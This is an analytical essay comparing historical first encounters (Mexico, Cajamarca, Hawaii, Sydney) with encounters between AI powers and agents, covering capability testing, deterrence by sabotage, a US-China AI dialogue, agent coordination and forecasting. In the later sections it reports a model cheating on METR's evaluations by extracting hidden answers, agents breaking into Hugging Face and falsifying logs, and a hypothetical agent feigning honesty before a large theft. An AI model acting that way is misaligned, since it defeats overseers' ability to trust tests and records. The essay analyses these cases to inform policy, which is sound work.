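In a popular version of the conquest of Mexico, the Mexica took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl, returning from the east as he had promised. The literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov built on this story in *The Conquest of America* (1982), arguing that the Spaniards won because they were better at reading and manipulating signs. In his view, the Mexica read omens to learn what would happen, while the Spaniards studied other people to decide what to do, and this left the Mexica poor at improvising when something new arrived.

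Townsend argues that the story that people in Mexico took Cortés for a god is a later invention. Cortés himself never wrote this. One of the first printed versions, from 1552, is by a chaplain who had never been to Mexico. The fullest account is in the Florentine Codex, which a Spanish friar compiled with Nahua assistants from the 1550s onwards. The assistants came from the city's old elite, which people blamed for failing to foresee the invasion. A story full of omens would have helped to excuse their families.

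The Nahuas, the wider group of peoples to which the Mexica belonged, called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". But the word could also mean a powerful and unpredictable being, or a person who played a god in a ceremony. The Nahuas normally named people after their town or social role, and the Spaniards had neither in the Nahua world. The historian Matthew Restall has also attacked the story that the Nahuas took the Spaniards for gods. According to The New York Review of Books, he treats European accounts of the conquest as "mythistory", based on the record but shaped for political gain.

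Moctezuma's actions look practical. After a Spanish ship appeared in 1517, he had the coast watched. When Cortés landed, he sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats, and he later asked priests and sages to search their books for anything about the strangers, but they found nothing. Some of this comes from the same late sources as the story that the Spaniards were taken for gods, but Cortés himself wrote that Moctezuma's messengers were in every town he passed through. Moctezuma was skilled at reading people but had few precedents to draw on. The Spaniards had been printing reports about the Americas for years, while the Mexica had no books about Spain.

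### Peace in Tenochtitlan

On 8 November 1519 Moctezuma let Cortés into Tenochtitlan, and the two sides lived there without open war for about six months. The Spaniards numbered about five hundred in a city of perhaps a quarter of a million people.

Townsend explains why neither side attacked. Moctezuma knew that the Spaniards won battles in open country. Even if he had beaten them with greater numbers, heavy losses outside his capital would have encouraged his subject towns to rebel. By hosting the Spaniards, the Mexica could watch them and hope they would leave. Cortés depended on the city for food and was waiting for ships from Spain. This peace did not require either side to trust the other or understand its customs.

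Cortés claimed that he arrested Moctezuma within a week, but Townsend dates the arrest to April 1520, when a second Spanish force landed with orders to arrest Cortés. *Surrender, coexistence and death in Tenochtitlán*, a review of Spanish and indigenous accounts, concludes that the accounts describe a pact, not a typical arrest.

In May, while Cortés was away dealing with his rivals, the commander he had left behind attacked a religious festival and killed hundreds of unarmed warriors and nobles. He apparently feared an uprising, according to Macmillan's *Visual Source 13.3*. He may have mistaken the dancing for preparation for an attack. If so, this was the encounter's clearest case of a dangerous misreading. But he was outnumbered and cut off, and he could have thought it safer to kill the city's leading warriors while they were unarmed. The massacre started the uprising, and the Mexica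 drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses.

### Two ideas of war

Cortés returned in 1521 with many more indigenous allies and besieged the city for 75 days. Clendinnen's essay describes two incompatible ideas of war. Mexica warriors admired single combat between matched opponents and despised killing from a distance. Their idea of a fight did not include a siege that starved women and children. Cortés expected defenders who were plainly beaten to ask for terms. The Mexica kept refusing his offers, and he destroyed a city that he had wanted to present to his king intact.

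Todorov and others also blamed the Mexica's defeat partly on their wish to take captives for sacrifice instead of killing enemies on the spot. Martin (2022) disputes this in *A Reevaluation of the Role of War Captives in the Aztec Empire*. One chronicler's figures suggest 250 to 300 sacrifices a year in Tenochtitlan, and the victims included women, children and slaves, so the army did not need to plan its battles around captives.

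The Mexica also changed how they fought, making longer spears to use against horsemen and steering their canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire. Townsend reports Clendinnen's finding that they often killed Spaniards with a blow to the back of the head, the way they killed criminals. After one victory they sacrificed their Spanish prisoners on high towers. Cortés wrote in a letter, reproduced in Fitch's *Mexicas Sacrifice Spaniards*, that they did it to terrify the rest of his army. Different ideas of war may help explain why the siege was so hard to end, but they do little to explain who won.

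### Cajamarca in 1532

Eleven years later, Francisco Pizarro marched into the Inca Empire with 168 men. The Inca ruler, Atahualpa, had just won a civil war and was camped near the town of Cajamarca with an army of tens of thousands. On 16 November he came to meet Pizarro in the town square with several thousand attendants, few of them properly armed. A friar handed him a religious book, and he threw it to the ground. The Spaniards then attacked, killed a great many of his attendants and captured him. He paid an enormous ransom in gold and silver, but they executed him the following year.

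When Atahualpa threw down the book, the Spaniards took it as an insult to God. He had probably never seen a book, and it is hard to know what he meant. But Pizarro had hidden his cavalry and guns around the square before the friar spoke, so the act gave him an excuse for an ambush he had already prepared.

Pizarro knew what Cortés had done in Mexico. Spaniards had also seized local rulers in the Caribbean, and they generally looked for whoever held the highest authority, although *Old World Princes And New World Potentates* notes that it could be hard to tell who mattered in an unfamiliar culture. Atahualpa probably knew nothing about Mexico, but according to Spanish accounts, an envoy who had visited Pizarro's camp told him that the strangers were few and not very formidable.

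Atahualpa therefore lacked information that his opponent had, as Russia did in 1904. A cleverer adviser could not have deduced Moctezuma's fate from the number of Pizarro's horses, but he could have asked more about how the Spaniards had treated people on the coast and advised Atahualpa to stay outside the town. Both leaders extrapolated confidently, Pizarro from other people's conquests and Atahualpa from the size of his army. Pizarro had the more relevant precedent, but he was also lucky that Atahualpa agreed to come, because his small force would otherwise have been in serious trouble.

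### Captain Cook in Hawaii

The British explorer James Cook had more experience of first encounters than almost anyone alive when he anchored off the island of Hawaii on 17 January 1779. He arrived during the Makahiki, a festival for the god Lono, and the Hawaiians received him with ceremonies and plenty of food. He left on 4 February, but a storm damaged a mast and he returned a week later to a much cooler welcome. Some Hawaiians then took one of his boats. On 14 February Cook went ashore with armed marines to hold the king hostage until the boat was returned. This method had usually worked for him on other Pacific islands, but now a crowd gathered, word came that the British had shot a chief across the bay, and the Hawaiians killed Cook and four marines.

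The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that Hawaiians had received Cook as a form of the god Lono. In the ritual calendar, the king's power returns when Lono's season ends, so Cook seemed to threaten the king when he came back after the festival. The Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere replied in 1992 that Europeans had invented the story that Hawaiians took Cook for a god. He argued that the Hawaiians gave Cook the name Lono but treated him as a chief and judged him by what he did, which he called practical rationality. Sahlins answered that different cultures have different rationalities. *Different cultures, different rationalities* (Lukes, 2000) takes up that phrase to reopen an older philosophical debate about whether standards of reasoning vary between societies.

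Borofsky (1997), in *Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins*, thinks Obeyesekere and Sahlins are partly talking past each other. Obeyesekere mostly raises doubts about sources that missionaries influenced. Sahlins combines many more sources and looks for points on which they agree. Such agreement strengthens his case only if the sources are independent, and many writers on Cook had read one another. Sahlins also concedes that Hawaiians "knew how to overcome their ritual scruples", so the two men disagree less than their tone suggests.

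People facing strangers probably start from what they know and drop it when they can see that it is wrong. The friar Motolinía, who came to Mexico soon after the conquest, wrote that the first villagers to see Spanish cavalry thought each horse and rider were one creature. They corrected the mistake within days. Beliefs about intentions are harder to correct, because strangers can hide what they intend.

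If Sahlins is right, Cook could have seen why returning in February was dangerous only if he knew the Hawaiian calendar. If Obeyesekere is right, Cook needed only to consider how people anywhere might react to foreigners who seize their king. On either view, he relied too heavily on taking rulers hostage because it had worked on other islands.

### Wendt's two actors

In 1992 the political scientist Alexander Wendt used an imaginary first encounter to argue against the view that states without a common government must fear one another. Two actors, ego and alter, meet with no history between them. Each wants to survive, and neither has a built-in desire for conquest. Ego makes a gesture, such as laying down its arms or advancing. Alter interprets the gesture and responds, ego interprets the response, and after many rounds each has fairly stable expectations of the other. They may become enemies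 or friends, depending on what they do.

Wendt argued that a society meeting strangers should not assume the worst before their first gesture. If aliens arrived with a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, people would treat them as a threat. If one ship came and seemed to offer peace, people would stay alert but probably try to reassure the visitors. He argued that society would be impossible if everyone acted on the worst possibility instead of the likely one.

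Two actors without a history are hard to find. E-International Relations' *An Ontological Review of Wendt's 'Anarchy Is What States Make of It'* objects that Wendt claims to start before any interaction but already presupposes the actors. Moctezuma and Cortés each brought a lifetime of dealing with other neighbours and rivals. Wendt also says that the actor receiving a gesture will judge it partly by what they would mean by it themselves, which leads to misreading when two societies use opposite codes.

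A more serious objection is that one early mistake may be fatal. Let *h* be the chance that the strangers are hostile, *L* the loss from welcoming hostile strangers and *F* the loss from attacking peaceful ones. If attacking first removes the danger, it is the better choice when *hL* > (1 − *h*)*F*, or

*h* > *F*/(*F* + *L*).

If *L* is 1,000 and *F* is 10, a 1% chance of hostility is enough to justify an attack.

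Peaceful gestures may reduce *h* only slowly, because hostile strangers have a reason to make them too. Suppose *h* starts at 20%, and peaceful strangers make a friendly gesture 90% of the time and hostile ones 60% of the time. Three friendly gestures in a row reduce *h* to about 7%. It takes eight to bring it below 1%, and by then a hostile visitor may be inside the city. If hostile strangers imitate peaceful ones perfectly, the gestures don't change *h* at all. Wendt accepts that a single predator can force everyone else to arm, but he thinks they should wait until one appears. That would have been too late for Atahualpa, because Pizarro captured him at their first meeting.

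The calculation leaves out the options that lie between welcoming visitors and attacking them. A host can meet visitors in the open, keep an army nearby or refuse to let the ruler go in person. These precautions reduce *L* and leave time to learn. Attacking first may also fail, or make an enemy of people who will come back with more ships.

Arthur Phillip, governor of the British colony founded at Sydney in 1788, survived an early mistake. In their first days ashore, his men and local Aboriginal people danced together on a beach. Phillip wanted good relations and discouraged shooting, but in 1789 he had a man named Bennelong kidnapped to serve as an interpreter. Bennelong escaped, and at a meeting in September 1790 one of the men with him speared Phillip through the shoulder. Phillip forbade retaliation, and within weeks Bennelong's people were visiting the settlement regularly.

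Clendinnen, who also wrote a book about these years, thinks the spearing was a ritual punishment, after which the Aboriginal side considered the matter closed. If so, Phillip helped keep the peace without knowing what the spearing meant. Her evidence comes from the colonists' letters and journals, and Eureka Street's *Delicate steps* notes that she does not claim her reading is objectively true. Phillip could wait because one wound did not endanger the colony. Three months later, after a spear fatally wounded his gamekeeper, he sent soldiers to take revenge, but they caught nobody. The colony kept spreading over Aboriginal land, and smallpox had killed a large part of the local population in 1789.

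### Violence without misunderstanding

The Tlaxcalans, the Spaniards' most important allies, shared a language and many customs with the Mexica, but the two peoples were bitter enemies before Cortés arrived. Not Even Past criticizes Restall but credits him with showing that Tlaxcalan and Texcocan lords led the massacres at Cholula and Texcoco, two cities in the same region. Oxford University Press describes Spanish massacres and slave raids through much of the two years before the siege. The Spaniards wanted gold, land and slaves, and understanding Nahua customs better would not have changed that.

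Disease and unequal power also caused much of the damage. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor and a large part of the population. Townsend does not think smallpox decided the war, because it struck the Spaniards' allies as well. She gives more weight to horses, steel and above all ships, which kept bringing men and weapons. She thinks some Spanish expedition would have conquered the Mexica sooner or later.

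Societies could understand some of each other's messages without sharing customs. The Tlaxcalans first fought Cortés, then made peace after he burned more than ten of their villages. They could understand the threat without knowing anything about Spain, though they would have needed to know a good deal about it to judge whether the Spanish would keep a promise.

Moctezuma's offer of tribute shows that a perfect interpreter might have changed little. In Fearon's terms, a yearly payment could have suited both sides better than war. But Cortés risked punishment for leaving Cuba and needed more than a payment to save himself. He also could not have guaranteed that the next captain to land would respect the deal. Misunderstanding better explains particular deaths, such as Cook's, and perhaps when the fighting in Tenochtitlan began.

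## First encounters between AI powers

Armies already use AI to pick targets and steer drones, but no two major powers have fought a war in which both depended on advanced AI systems. Governments that rely on these systems therefore have no witnesses to consult, whereas Atahualpa could have learned about Pizarro from people who had already met him. A different problem arises when AI agents bargain for their owners, because two competent agents from different developers may still misread each other's first offer.

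### How strong is the system?

A government may not know how capable its own AI system is. In June 2026 METR (2026), an American organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. But Sol often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and the estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts.

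| Scoring of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest because the definition of success differs, so more tests of the same kind would not close the gap. A military planner might not want METR's usual rule, because an agent that breaks into a test's hidden files has failed as a programmer but has shown a skill useful in a cyber attack.

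METR could still judge, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. But OpenAI had given METR the finished model and its raw reasoning, and a rival government would have to guess from much less. Results on software tasks are also a poor guide to how a system performs when an enemy feeds it false data. METR noticed too that Sol, unlike Newport's torpedoes, reasoned about the evaluation itself, which makes its behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

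Rival governments share much of this uncertainty, but if one government's analysts accept the lowest estimate and the other's accept the highest, they will plan for very different systems.

### Can AI find every missile?

Some analysts fear that AI will combine satellite images, radar and intercepted signals well enough to track every nuclear missile a country has, even those on submarines and moving trucks, and that a rival might then think it could destroy them all in a single strike.

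Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, disputes this in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). In a review also titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) describes Geist's claim that adversaries can still hide by moving, using complex surroundings and staying ambiguous. Geist thinks the obstacle is reasoning under uncertainty, and that better sensors do not remove it. In another review, *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin (2025) calls the book essential reading.

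A tracking program has to infer what is on the ground from signals that the enemy can partly control. The enemy can also use AI to design decoys and false signals that mislead the program. Geist calls AI systems used this way "fog-of-war machines". Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* notes that they might allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

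Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding them all is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. If deception cuts the chance for each launcher to 90%, ten will survive on average. The attacker may have measured the 99% in exercises against its own trucks, and could not be sure before attacking that the figure applied to the enemy's launchers.

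Geist's argument is a good reason to doubt that a first strike would work, but governments may not accept it. An attacker could trust an impressive tracking system too much, and a defender could wrongly conclude that its submarines can now be tracked. Horowitz (2026), writing in the *Texas National Security Review*, thinks that nuclear states are less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are more confident that they can retaliate, though he acknowledges that the evidence is still early. If he is right, a state that wrongly fears for its submarines might hand more decisions to machines.

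### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A government may also attack a rival's AI before it is finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a theory of deterrence based on this threat, named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under this theory, each power does not race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it expects its rivals to disable the attempt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a standoff may be the default. It describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and corrupted models to attacks that destroy data centres or chip supply chains.

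The theory starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival. If the rival loses control of the system, everybody is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everybody else. This is persuasive if one project suddenly gains an overwhelming lead, but less so if several countries advance together or if turning better AI into military power takes years. Governments have also tolerated frightening shifts in power before. The United States, for example, considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964 but let it go ahead.

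The saboteur must also recognise a dangerous project in time. Satellite images can show a large data centre but not what its computers are doing. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold called this an observability problem in 2025 and warned that a state could miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project. METR's difficulties with Sol support his warning, because METR had direct access to a finished model, while a saboteur has to judge an unfinished one from abroad.

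Suppose a rival's success would cost a state 100, sabotage would cost it 20 in retaliation, and sabotage has an even chance of stopping the project. If *q* is the chance that the project would otherwise succeed, sabotage is worthwhile when

0.5 × 100*q* > 20,

which means when *q* is above 40%. Suppose the developer has seen its system fail repeatedly and puts *q* at 10%. It will expect no attack and carry on. A rival that has seen only the published successes may put *q* at 60% and attack. Both understood the threat perfectly well, but it failed to deter because they disagreed about the project.

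Sabotage also might not work for long. A trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy, and wrecking a building does not erase what the researchers know. As with other secret cyber weapons, threatening a specific cyberattack would also help the developer fix the vulnerability it relies on. A state can threaten missile strikes openly, but they are far more likely than cyberattacks to start a war.

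Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to reduce that danger by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities. Moving data centres away from cities would save lives in an attack, but a missile that hit a remote one in the United States or China would still hit the territory of a nuclear power.

In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected to comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A state that threatens nuclear retaliation needs to act only after a visible attack, whereas under MAIM it has to act beforehand, based on a forecast of what a project will become. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, also at RAND, have studied preventive attack in a race for advanced AI. They argue that the risk of such an attack depends on what leaders believe about the coming shift in power, the chance of stopping it and the losses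 they would suffer by trying, so a leader who is unsure about any of these has a reason to wait.

A defender of MAIM can reply that a threat may deter even if it is not certain to work. A company might well hesitate to spend tens of billions of dollars on a data centre it had an even chance of losing. But a saboteur who doubts that an attack will work is also more likely to hold back, and a developer that knows this may take the risk. The theory gives good reasons to expect some sabotage, but it does not show that both sides will recognise the same limit.

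### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue in which they could discuss such limits. It came out of that month's trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue and had already held a first session. The governments also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. They announced the dialogue under different names, with Washington calling it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and Beijing an AI dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

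Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups as possible topics for the US-China AI dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech on 10 November, he said the US and China expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

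The planned US-China AI incident channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. He thinks a likely trigger for notification is an AI agent that gets into another country's computers without permission.

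Such a channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, if the government whose agent caused the accident can find out what happened. It may not be able to if the agent has falsified its logs. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A government that trusted such logs would unknowingly pass on false information. A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so the message alone would be weak evidence that it was one.

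On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Three days later the two presidents met in Shenzhen, where Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI, without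 details. United Daily News, a Taiwanese outlet, gave 27 November as the date of the next session.

The dialogue therefore covers accidents and testing better than it covers the fear behind MAIM, which is that one side will soon be far ahead. Sharing test methods could also help a little with that fear, because two governments that score cheating the same way would at least be arguing about the same number.

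### Agents that have practised only with themselves

Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. To test how these agents play with unfamiliar agents, researchers use cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs.

Hengyuan Hu, Adam Lerer and colleagues explained the difficulty with a game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same one, both get its reward, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that practise together will settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time. But a stranger that trained in the same way may have settled on any of the nine, so the chance that their choices match is only one in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. Strangers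 would do much better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

Agents can learn to do this if training scrambles the arbitrary labels. Let π be an agent's way of playing, let *J* be the average score of a pair, and let φ be a random relabelling of things that are interchangeable, such as the nine equal levers. Self-play looks for the π that maximises *J*(π, π). Other-play maximises

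E<sub>φ</sub>[*J*(π, φ(π))].

The agent still practises with a version of itself, but that version may have different names for the levers, so a private agreement on "lever four" is useless.

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give a limited number of hints about colour or number. A pair can agree that a hint about red also means "throw away your oldest card", but a new partner would not know this. Agents trained by a strong self-play method averaged about 24 with their usual partners and 2.5 with unfamiliar partners trained by the same method. Other-play raised the score with unfamiliar partners to about 15, and to 22 with an additional training task. Scores with usual partners changed little, so a developer who tested only those pairings would have missed the improvement.

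These results are now old, and the remedy was narrow. It relied on knowing in advance that Hanabi's colours were interchangeable, and on both agents using the same training method. Nobody can list the interchangeable features of a negotiation over territory.

Agents built on language models have an advantage because they learned from human writing and so share many conventions from the start. In *LLM-Coordination*, Saaket Agashe and colleagues found that such agents coped well with unfamiliar partners in cooperative games where the right move depended mainly on the visible situation. They had more trouble when they had to work out what a partner believed or intended.

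Language-model agents can also form new conventions among themselves. In a 2025 experiment by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, agents were paired at random, chose names from a list and scored points when their choices matched. Each agent remembered only its own recent games, but the whole population soon used the same name. Small groups that stuck to another name could sometimes get everyone else to switch to it. If two companies each run large numbers of agents, the two groups could therefore develop different habits without anyone choosing them.

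The 2024 Concordia contest tested language-model agents in simulated social situations where interests partly conflict, such as haggling over a price or organising a strike. Entrants submitted agents, which the organisers then tried with unfamiliar partners in new scenarios. Chandler Smith and colleagues reported in 2025 that the agents were still far from cooperating reliably, especially when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. A language model also narrated the scenarios and determined the result of each action, as an umpire does in a wargame, so an agent could have scored well by acting in ways that suited that model.

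### Same facts, different bargains

Two agents can speak the same language, know the same facts and still fail to agree. One reason is that they may model the situation differently. To address this, Clifton proposes collaborative game specification, in which agents agree on a description of the game before they bargain within it.

Suppose two agents, A and B, are dividing 100. Each demands what it expects to get without a deal, plus half of what a deal would add. A thinks that without a deal it would get 40 and B would get 10. A deal would then add 50, so A demands 40 + 25 = 65. B expects the reverse and also demands 65. The demands total 130, so the agents cannot settle even though they use the same fair rule. If they average their two models, each would get 25 without a deal, and the rule gives them 50 each. Both prefer that to the 40 they originally expected without a deal.

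The averaging gives both agents a reason to exaggerate. If A claims it would get 60 without a deal while B reports honestly, A's share rises to 55. If A claims 90, B's share falls to 37.5, and B will reject the deal. Clifton's procedure therefore works best where agents can check each other's models or limit how much each can exaggerate.

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Julian Stastny, Maxime Riché and colleagues, 2021) shows that agents can also disagree about what is fair. Suppose one joint plan gives agent A 8 points and agent B 3, another gives each of them 5, and each gets 1 if they fail to agree. An agent trained to maximise the total will insist on the first plan, and one trained to keep payoffs equal will insist on the second. If both also punish uncooperative partners, each will treat the other's choice as cheating, and they may keep getting 1 each even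 if both know all the payoffs.

In the experiments, learning methods that produce cooperation between agents with the same norm often failed when the norms differed. Agents that could follow more than one norm cooperated significantly more often. But an agent that always yields gives its partner an incentive to claim whichever norm benefits the partner most, while one that never yields will sometimes fail to reach a deal. Stastny and colleagues concluded that flexibility cannot remove this trade-off. Greater intelligence may not remove it either, since both agents can fully understand the problem and still want different plans.

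### Disclosure, shared models and small trials

Disclosure helps most when one side knows something that the other could verify. An agent could show its partner records of past deals, or even its code. But reading the code of a large neural network does not reveal how it will behave in every situation, and METR could not determine how capable Sol was even with access to Sol's raw reasoning. A partner that obtains a full copy of the agent could also search it for offers or phrases that make the agent concede too much. The partner may also doubt whoever vouches for the agent. METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but a foreign government would find that hard to check.

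Agreeing on a model can prevent the failure in which each side demands 65. But a shared model can still be wrong, and an agreement based on it may break down later unless the agents have arranged in advance to renegotiate.

Small trial dealings are the best way to resolve clashing conventions. Two Hanabi agents that misread each other's hints lose points immediately, and neither has a reason to hide the problem. Software agents can also play thousands of practice rounds before anything important is at stake, which Cook and the Hawaiians could not do.

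Trials reveal much less about intentions. Suppose two agents make eleven deals, with stakes that double from 1 to 1,024. An honest deal gives each side 20% of the stake, while a cheat takes the whole stake and ends the relationship. More capable cheats would be better at waiting, and a patient one will behave perfectly in the first ten deals, because cheating in any of them, even for 512, would forfeit the chance to take 1,024. Its partner will have seen the same ten honest deals that an honest agent would have provided.

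The partner can protect itself by keeping each stake small compared with the value of future business, but a dispute over territory or a race for superintelligence may not divide into small deals. Also, if a developer replaces the model behind an agent, the record of past trials may no longer apply, and the other side may not know about the change.

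## How forecasters and AI agents behave when precedent runs out

An agent that trusts a partner because of ten honest deals is forecasting from a record, and its forecast will be wrong if the eleventh deal differs from the first ten. Researchers have decades of data on how well people forecast and a few years on how well AI systems do. Most of this data concerns questions that resemble earlier ones, but some recent studies have tested AI models in situations where the past was a poor guide.

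Calibration measures how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If 40% of the questions in a set turn out "yes", someone who answers 40% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which questions are more likely to turn out "yes".

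A good overall record can also hide poor calibration on unfamiliar questions. Suppose a forecaster is always 90% confident. She is right 90% of the time on questions that resemble past cases, which make up 95% of the total, and half the time on the rest. Overall she is right 88% of the time, and it would take about 900 forecasts to distinguish that two-point shortfall from chance. If a government hires her for her record and then asks about the first use of a weapon, it is relying on her judgement about unfamiliar questions, which make up only 5% of that record.

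### The human record

In the 1980s the American psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts. They made tens of thousands of forecasts over about twenty years, and on average were less accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue. More than a quarter of the events they considered certain never happened. Their accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away.

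Some people forecast much better. Tetlock helped run the winning team in the American intelligence tournament that supplied Friedman's forecasts, and the team called the most accurate 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". Most of them stayed accurate in later years, so they were not just lucky. They typically started from how often similar events had happened and adjusted in small steps as news arrived. This works well if there are similar events to count, and most of the tournament's questions had answers within a year.

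Superforecasters did less well on AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, asked about the chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put it at 2.3% on average and a group of AI specialists at 8.6%. Systems from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated several other measures of AI progress, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the miss. They seem to have expected the future to look too much like the past, and the specialists' extra knowledge helped only a little.

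AI forecasters have been catching up with the best human forecasters. The institute also runs ForecastBench, a continuing test on questions that nobody can answer yet. In October 2025 it reported an average squared error of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best AI model. A linear projection of the models' past scores had them matching superforecasters around November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. Many of the questions concern share prices, temperatures and other series with long histories, so even a model that matched superforecasters would have shown its skill mainly where there is plenty of precedent.

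### Too sure of new questions

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The models were right 64% to 69% of the time, compared with 60% for answering "no" to every question. Nel had told them to be calibrated, but when they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time, depending on the model. Tetlock's experts were wrong about as often on outcomes they considered certain.

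Some of the study's more dramatic figures are less reliable. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right on only 34% of its most confident forecasts, but also that it was wrong on about 28% of them. The instructions were to give the chance that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once in 300 questions, so it was probably stating its confidence in whichever answer it chose. If so, the scoring would count a confident, correct "no" as a bad mistake.

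Most of the questions were about sport, politics and entertainment, so the models had plenty of similar cases to learn from, but they were still overconfident.

### Countries that get little news coverage

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, July 2026) tested two models from 2024, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 22 countries, including some that probably appeared less in the models' training data. Myanmar had 0.29 English-language news articles per recorded conflict event, while Israel had 63.9. The models had to predict whether deaths in a country over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level.

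Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from seven little-covered countries, though it happened in only 53. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, which get heavy coverage relative to their level of violence. It missed all five escalations, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into types instead of forecasting.

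This is partly a result of the test, which gave the models only the country's name and the dates. A person told only "South Sudan, March 2025" would also have little reason to change her answer from month to month. GPT-4o's blanket "no" was right in 115 of 120 cases, or 96%. Llama's blanket "yes" is harder to defend, because it was wrong three times in four. A simple statistical model beat both, but it also had figures on recent deaths.

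A second test was fairer because the language models were also given the number of conflict events in each of the previous three months. GPT-4o then detected three of the five escalations it had missed, but both language models did worse overall. Nemkova scored them from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of escalations detected. GPT-4o fell from 0.333 to 0.168 and Llama from 0.374 to 0.252, while the statistical model scored 0.402. The comparison was still unequal because the language models lacked the death counts, but they clearly made poor use of the new figures.

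### A war in progress

Newer models were better at identifying when a precedent might not apply. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger attack on Iran than the one of June 2025. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, picked eleven moments from the day before the attack to 6 March. For each, they gave several models news articles published before it and asked what would happen next. The war began after the models' training had ended, so its course was not in their training data.

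The obvious precedent was the twelve-day war of June 2025, in which the United States bombed Fordow and Iran responded weakly to the American strikes. Several models considered that war a poor guide. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that Iran's leaders had already survived one American attack and were now less afraid of total war. This is a good counterexample to the idea that models simply extend the last case, although they may have taken the argument from commentators, since each prompt could include up to 480,000 characters of news.

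At first the models still tended to forecast that the war would be contained quickly, but they predicted a longer war as it spread. Their political forecasts differed. Before the attack, reports of progress in talks between the United States and Iran led GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash to rate diplomacy more highly than Claude did. Gemini later rated British involvement as fairly likely, partly because opposition politicians were demanding it. Li and colleagues found the models more dependable on shipping, insurance and energy supplies, where past disruptions are a better guide.

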